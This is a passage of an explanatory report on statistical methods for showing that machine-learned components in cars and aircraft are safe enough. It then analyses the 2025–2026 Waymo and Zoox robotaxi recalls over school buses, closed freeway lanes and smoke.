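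A new city changes the distribution of inputs even if the software stays the same. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 27.5 million of them in the new city, the upper bound for that city alone is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. To use the other 247.5 million miles as evidence about the new city, developers have to argue that its streets are similar to those already driven in every respect that affects errors.

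BMW's framework includes monitoring after release to find differences between the modelled and the real environment. Werling and colleagues mention that BMW can temporarily deactivate the system on particular stretches of road. This limits the harm from a wrong estimate but does not provide the missing evidence before release.

### Combining tests of components

Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building a system first and then trying to prove its safety by driving. They prefer to design a system with redundant parts, test each part and calculate the risk of the whole.

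Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 people. For k misses in n encounters, they estimate the miss probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same person is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

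Less testing is enough only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in 1 in 10,000 encounters a parked van hides the person from all three sensors. The car's true failure rate would be about 11 in 100,000, roughly ten times the estimate, but a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

Werling and colleagues first assume independence, but their full method includes conditions that affect several parts at once. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with longer braking distances.

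Planned experiments can reveal which factors affect a sensor's performance. In a simulation of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, 100 tests that changed one factor at a time failed to reveal that the vehicle's angle affected how early the sensor detected it. A set of 96 tests that covered every combination of four factors revealed this effect and showed that it depended on the automated car's speed. Engineers must still choose the right factors to vary.

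### Operational-profile models

An operational profile is a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × error rate within the cell)

With only two cells, day and night, the estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. Dong and colleagues use cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's probability from operational data and its error rate by testing random inputs inside it. Errors on slight variations of a recorded image therefore raise a detector's estimated failure rate, even if the detector is right about the recorded image.

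Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, which can stand for red and green traffic lights. With 62,500 cells, the estimated failure probability was 0.49%, compared with an ordinary test error of 1.8%. They take the low error rates within cells as a sign that the model is robust. These rates may also be low because many cells contain no labelled data. In those cells, the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, so an empty cell where the model is always wrong counts as error-free. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

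The reported upper bound, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate. It matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. Both values are below the test error, so sampling uncertainty alone does not explain the difference between the estimate and the test error.

Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these and test a random selection of cells. They assume that the data represent actual use, that inputs within a cell are equally likely and that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of cells. In the version that covers every cell, they also treat all the estimates as independent, which they concede is largely for mathematical convenience.

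### From an aviation target to a detector

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, from an acceptable failure rate to a requirement for a neural network. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so regulators would class a missing warning as a minor failure, for which the limit is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of 2 in 10,000 taxi operations for failing to confirm a sign.

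The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. A failure therefore takes at least 7 misses. If each image has an independent miss probability m, the failure probability is the sum, for j from 7 to 12, of

(number of ways to choose j images from 12) × mʲ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ʲ

This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at m = 12.4%. Pai requires m to be at most 10%, which gives a failure probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. A general statistical bound requires 26,393 independent samples to verify the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger deviation.

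The images in an approach show the same sign from nearly the same angle, so the network's errors on them are not independent. A network that misses 1 in 10 signs in every image of the approach, and never misses the others, also has a miss rate of 10% per image. But it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai accepts that independence does not hold but argues that it is still a reasonable assumption for setting requirements, provided that engineers verify those requirements on realistic image sequences. They then have to check the limit per taxi operation as well as the limit per image. By the rule of three, this takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. That is practical for a minor failure, but the same test would be impractical for a failure that may occur only once in a billion flight hours.

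### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car is first driven, its developers have some evidence from design reviews, simulation and component tests. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the results of driving, but they normally require a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Assessors rarely have good grounds for choosing one. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a partial belief and then use the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

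Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a car causes at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and they want 95% confidence that it causes no more than the human rate of 1.09. The least favourable distribution gives a 90% probability to a rate of exactly 0.1 and a 10% probability to a rate just above 1.09. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, they have grown by a factor of

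exp(n × (1.09 − 0.1) / 100 million)

The required factor is 19/9, or about 2.1, so n is about 75 million miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three.

The 200-million-mile reduction comes entirely from the initial 90%. If the assessors start at 50%, they need about 297 million miles. Dong and colleagues note that Bayesian methods need prior knowledge, which is hard to obtain for machine learning because learned functions lack robustness and have so many possible inputs. Developers who cannot support the 90% with evidence should not rely on the shorter distance.

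### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case brings these results together. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Burton sorts the evidence for a learned function into four categories, which roughly correspond to different parts of the chain from trigger to harm.

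| Category | Example for a pedestrian detector | Use in the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of failures | Share of people missed by the complete system in representative tests | Checks the calculated failure rate |
| Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies | Misses by distance, light and clothing, and runs of consecutive misses | Identifies triggers and the error rate for each |
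| Measures during operation | Share of the detector's misses that a radar catches | Gives the probability that a miss goes uncaught |
| Measures during design | More images with low sun, or a network better suited to the task | Lowers the error rate, which engineers then measure again |

A single category of evidence is usually not enough. Black-box tests include too few rare triggers, and a detailed study of the detector does not show how the rest of the car will respond to its errors. Burton writes that developers have to choose evidence that minimizes the "leap of faith" from measurements to actual performance.

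False alarms are often easy to filter out afterwards, but Burton notes that some missed detections may have no effective safeguard during operation. Developers may therefore accept a few more false alarms from the detector in return for fewer misses. If the evidence is still too weak, they have to improve the design or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive, and then repeat the assessment.

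Developers can easily end up collecting only evidence that favours their system. Chen and colleagues use the Assurance 2.0 framework, which requires developers to record possible counterarguments, known as defeaters. One defeater for the three-sensor calculation is that a van could hide a person from every sensor. The developers must either refute it, for example through tests with people behind parked vans, or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

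### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets. The validation targets are the test results that developers use to argue that they have met the criteria. Werling and colleagues object that the standard is vague about how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for its components. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap, because it assumes that engineers have already derived the requirements for the AI component.

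ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about the work that follows. Chen and colleagues list identifying AI-related hazards, checking the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring during operation. Developers who do all of this still need their own argument for why a particular miss rate is low enough.

In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to devices that use machine learning (ISO/TS 24971-2; ISO, 2026). The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

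Cross-industry guidance is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report that describes risk factors and available methods. A planned specification with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for using AI in safety functions, protecting AI systems with conventional safety functions, and using AI to develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

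### Whether the numbers are credible

Safety engineers have traditionally avoided assigning failure probabilities to software. Pai notes that aviation guidelines intentionally leave them out and rely on a rigorous development process instead. Part of the reason is that a program, unlike hardware, does not wear out or break at random, and with the same input and internal state it either always fails or never does.

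A trained network is deterministic, but Pai argues that a failure probability still makes sense because the inputs vary. If a detector makes errors on 2% of the images it processes, its failure probability is 2%, even though the result for each image is fixed. Burton considers statistical arguments unavoidable for learned functions because their environment is too complex to describe completely.

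A failure probability can be well defined and still be impossible to measure accurately enough. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, puts probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for certification. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events. Some assumptions behind safeguards cannot be checked before release, such as the assumption that the test set contains the right kinds of unfamiliar object.

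The National Academies propose that developers set and verify a level of accuracy for each scenario instead of relying on one average. This would prevent good results in ordinary traffic from hiding failures in rare scenarios. Developers would still need to know how often each scenario occurs to calculate the total risk, and their list of scenarios may be incomplete.

The examples above suggest that the objections are strongest against very small numbers obtained by multiplication. With 200 misses, sampling error makes the safeguard's failure rate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. A wrong assumption about shared causes changed the result by a factor of ten in both the low-sun chain and the three-sensor car. A confidence interval that covers only sampling error can therefore make an estimate look much more reliable than it is.

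Developers can test such an estimate in service before many people are hurt, because the earlier steps in the chain happen more often than the harm. In 10 million encounters, the low-sun chain predicts 200 misses by the detector, 10 of which get past the safeguard, and one injury. If the safeguard shares the detector's weakness, about 100 will get past it. That difference is far too large to be chance, but to count these misses, developers need a way to find people whom both the detector and the safeguard missed.

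## Robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026

Some evidence from robotaxis in service becomes public when a company recalls its software. In the United States, the company files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to cars that the company owns. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) includes a correction on this point, because an earlier version said that almost 4,000 cars were being taken off the road.

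Two recalls by Waymo and one by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, concern school buses, freeway roadworks and smoke. They address particular behaviours rather than overall safety, since Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. In one, according to the district, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

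Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and describes how the error arose. The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The features existed before this release but had not caused this behaviour.

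Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November they updated every affected car so that waiting for a bus takes precedence over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether a fix existed and whether Waymo would file a recall for it. On 2 December, after updating the whole fleet, Waymo decided to file one.

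Austin ISD counted five more violations after 5 November, when Waymo said in a letter that software updates were in place. The rollout took another 12 days, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Old software cannot explain a further violation on 1 December, which CBT News reports in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

The best-documented later case had a different mechanism. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other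 vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

The November update may have worked as intended here, since the car waited until a person gave it wrong information. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. A recording of what the assistant saw would help show whether the picture was inadequate or the assistant misjudged it.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the remedy and find the causes of the incidents that followed it, as Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on NHTSA's opening document, reports that the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential.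 Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Most incidents came after the fix, but this does not show that the fix was ineffective, because the period after it was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. The fleet's size and the number of school days also changed, so measuring the fix's effect would require the number of stopped buses that the cars met as well as the real incident totals. The later incidents do establish that the update did not eliminate the behaviour.

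### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The table lists the events of the following year in order. The dates up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the later dates come from the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

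| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
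| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the update |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
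| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

California's restriction came more than four months after the fleet received the June remedy. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets.

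In the June recall, Waymo says the incursions happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not identify the other hazards or say how many cars each reason applies to. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The software may have been avoiding merging traffic, which would fit the first reason, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

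The update addresses both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and slowing the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries, and Waymo says none occurred in the November encounters on Route 101.

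The 13 incursions in the recall happened on only three dates, probably because when one car mishandles a closure, every other car with the same software that reaches it that night can make the same mistake. The incursions should therefore not count as 13 independent failures.

Waymo first responded in April by improving awareness of planned closures. A month later, its cars entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between cones. Nobody has published how the three cars entered the closure in November. According to The Machine Record, a register that compiles press reports, one of the two new recalls concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car enters a closed freeway lane and keeps driving, and Waymo was still developing a remedy. The June update evidently did not cover every way into a closed lane. It may still have made incursions rarer, but outsiders can't check this without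 knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after the update.

### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came to a street where heavy smoke hid an active fire scene. The emergency crew had not yet put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed, and the crew afterwards placed cones across two of the three lanes.

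Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 vehicles with the software and reports no injuries. Zoox first strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released a software update on 15 July. Its review found no other event of this kind. Shortly before the recall, NHTSA's head told the industry to deal with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services, as Reuters reports in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

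Zoox writes that the update enhances an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its engineers had anticipated smoke in some form. They may not have anticipated smoke this dense at a scene without cones, which usually provide a second clue.

The repair is very hard to judge from a single event. The recalled software was in use for 83 days before the update. If the update had changed nothing and such events kept occurring at an average of one per 83 days, there would still be a 37% chance of no event in the next 83 days.

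### Possible causes

The field for describing the cause on NHTSA's form is blank in all three filings. Waymo partly explains the mechanism elsewhere on the form, in most detail for the school bus recall. But neither company discloses whether the parts at fault were trained or written by hand, what the training data contained, which tests the software had passed, or how often the cars had handled similar scenes correctly. The recalls could even involve ordinary programming errors, which would fall outside ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency.

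| Possible cause | Where it might apply | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Lanes closed by cones, dense smoke | Retraining the same network with more such scenes removes the error |
| A new learned model that is worse in some scenes | Prediction of what a school bus will do | On the same recorded encounters, the new model errs and the old one does not |
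| A badly chosen priority | School buses, closed lanes | Logs show that the software had recognised the stop arm or the closure before the car moved |
| A gap in the specification | Whether to clear the way for a stopped school bus, whether to enter smoke | The software meets every written requirement, and none covers the case |
| Too little information from the sensors | People and vehicles hidden by smoke | No software can find them in the recorded data in time to stop |
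| A programming error | All three recalls | The code differs from its design |

Waymo's account of the school bus incidents suggests that the software made a wrong prediction and also had a badly chosen priority. Waymo describes a remedy that changes the priority, but does not mention the predictions. The priority could have been the root cause, or engineers could have found it easier to make the car tolerate wrong predictions than to correct them. To find out which, engineers could replay the autumn encounters with the new priority and check whether the software still classifies the waiting car as an obstruction.

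The word "prioritise" could describe either a rule that a person wrote or a preference that a planner learned from recordings of driving. For the closed lanes, the logs would at least make it possible to distinguish between the two reasons Waymo gives. If the internal map of the scene already showed the closure when the car drove between the cones, more training images of cones would not have helped.

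A similar test would run the updated software on the Zoox recording. If the software detects the smoke early enough, the original sensor data contained the necessary information and the old software failed to use it. Otherwise, the car needs another sensor or a rule to slow down whenever it cannot see far enough ahead.

### Repair by software update

Updates reach a whole fleet quickly. Zoox released its update 25 days after the fire scene, and Waymo completed the school-bus update 56 days after the first event it knew of. But the school-bus error had also reached the fleet through an update, one meant to improve predictions. Waymo's software was built to handle the known scenario of stopping for a school bus. The update made that scenario unsafe again, even though nobody had changed the features that move the car out of a bus's way.

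Waymo was also already aware of roadworks, which are a category in its own collection of rare driving scenes. The developers had apparently missed a particular combination, such as a gap between cones beside some other hazard. Developers discover such combinations once the vehicles are in operation, and a fix for one may not fix similar ones.

Restricting where robotaxis drive does not require knowing why they failed. When a Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company changed its operations the same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). California's freeway restriction also does not depend on a diagnosis, and it stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

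In November 2025, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to accept a comparable limit and stop driving at the times when children usually get on and off buses. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and did not suspend service, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The pause would have taken Waymo's cars off the road during some of the company's busiest hours. It would also have kept the car away from the bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, regardless of the remote assistant's answer.
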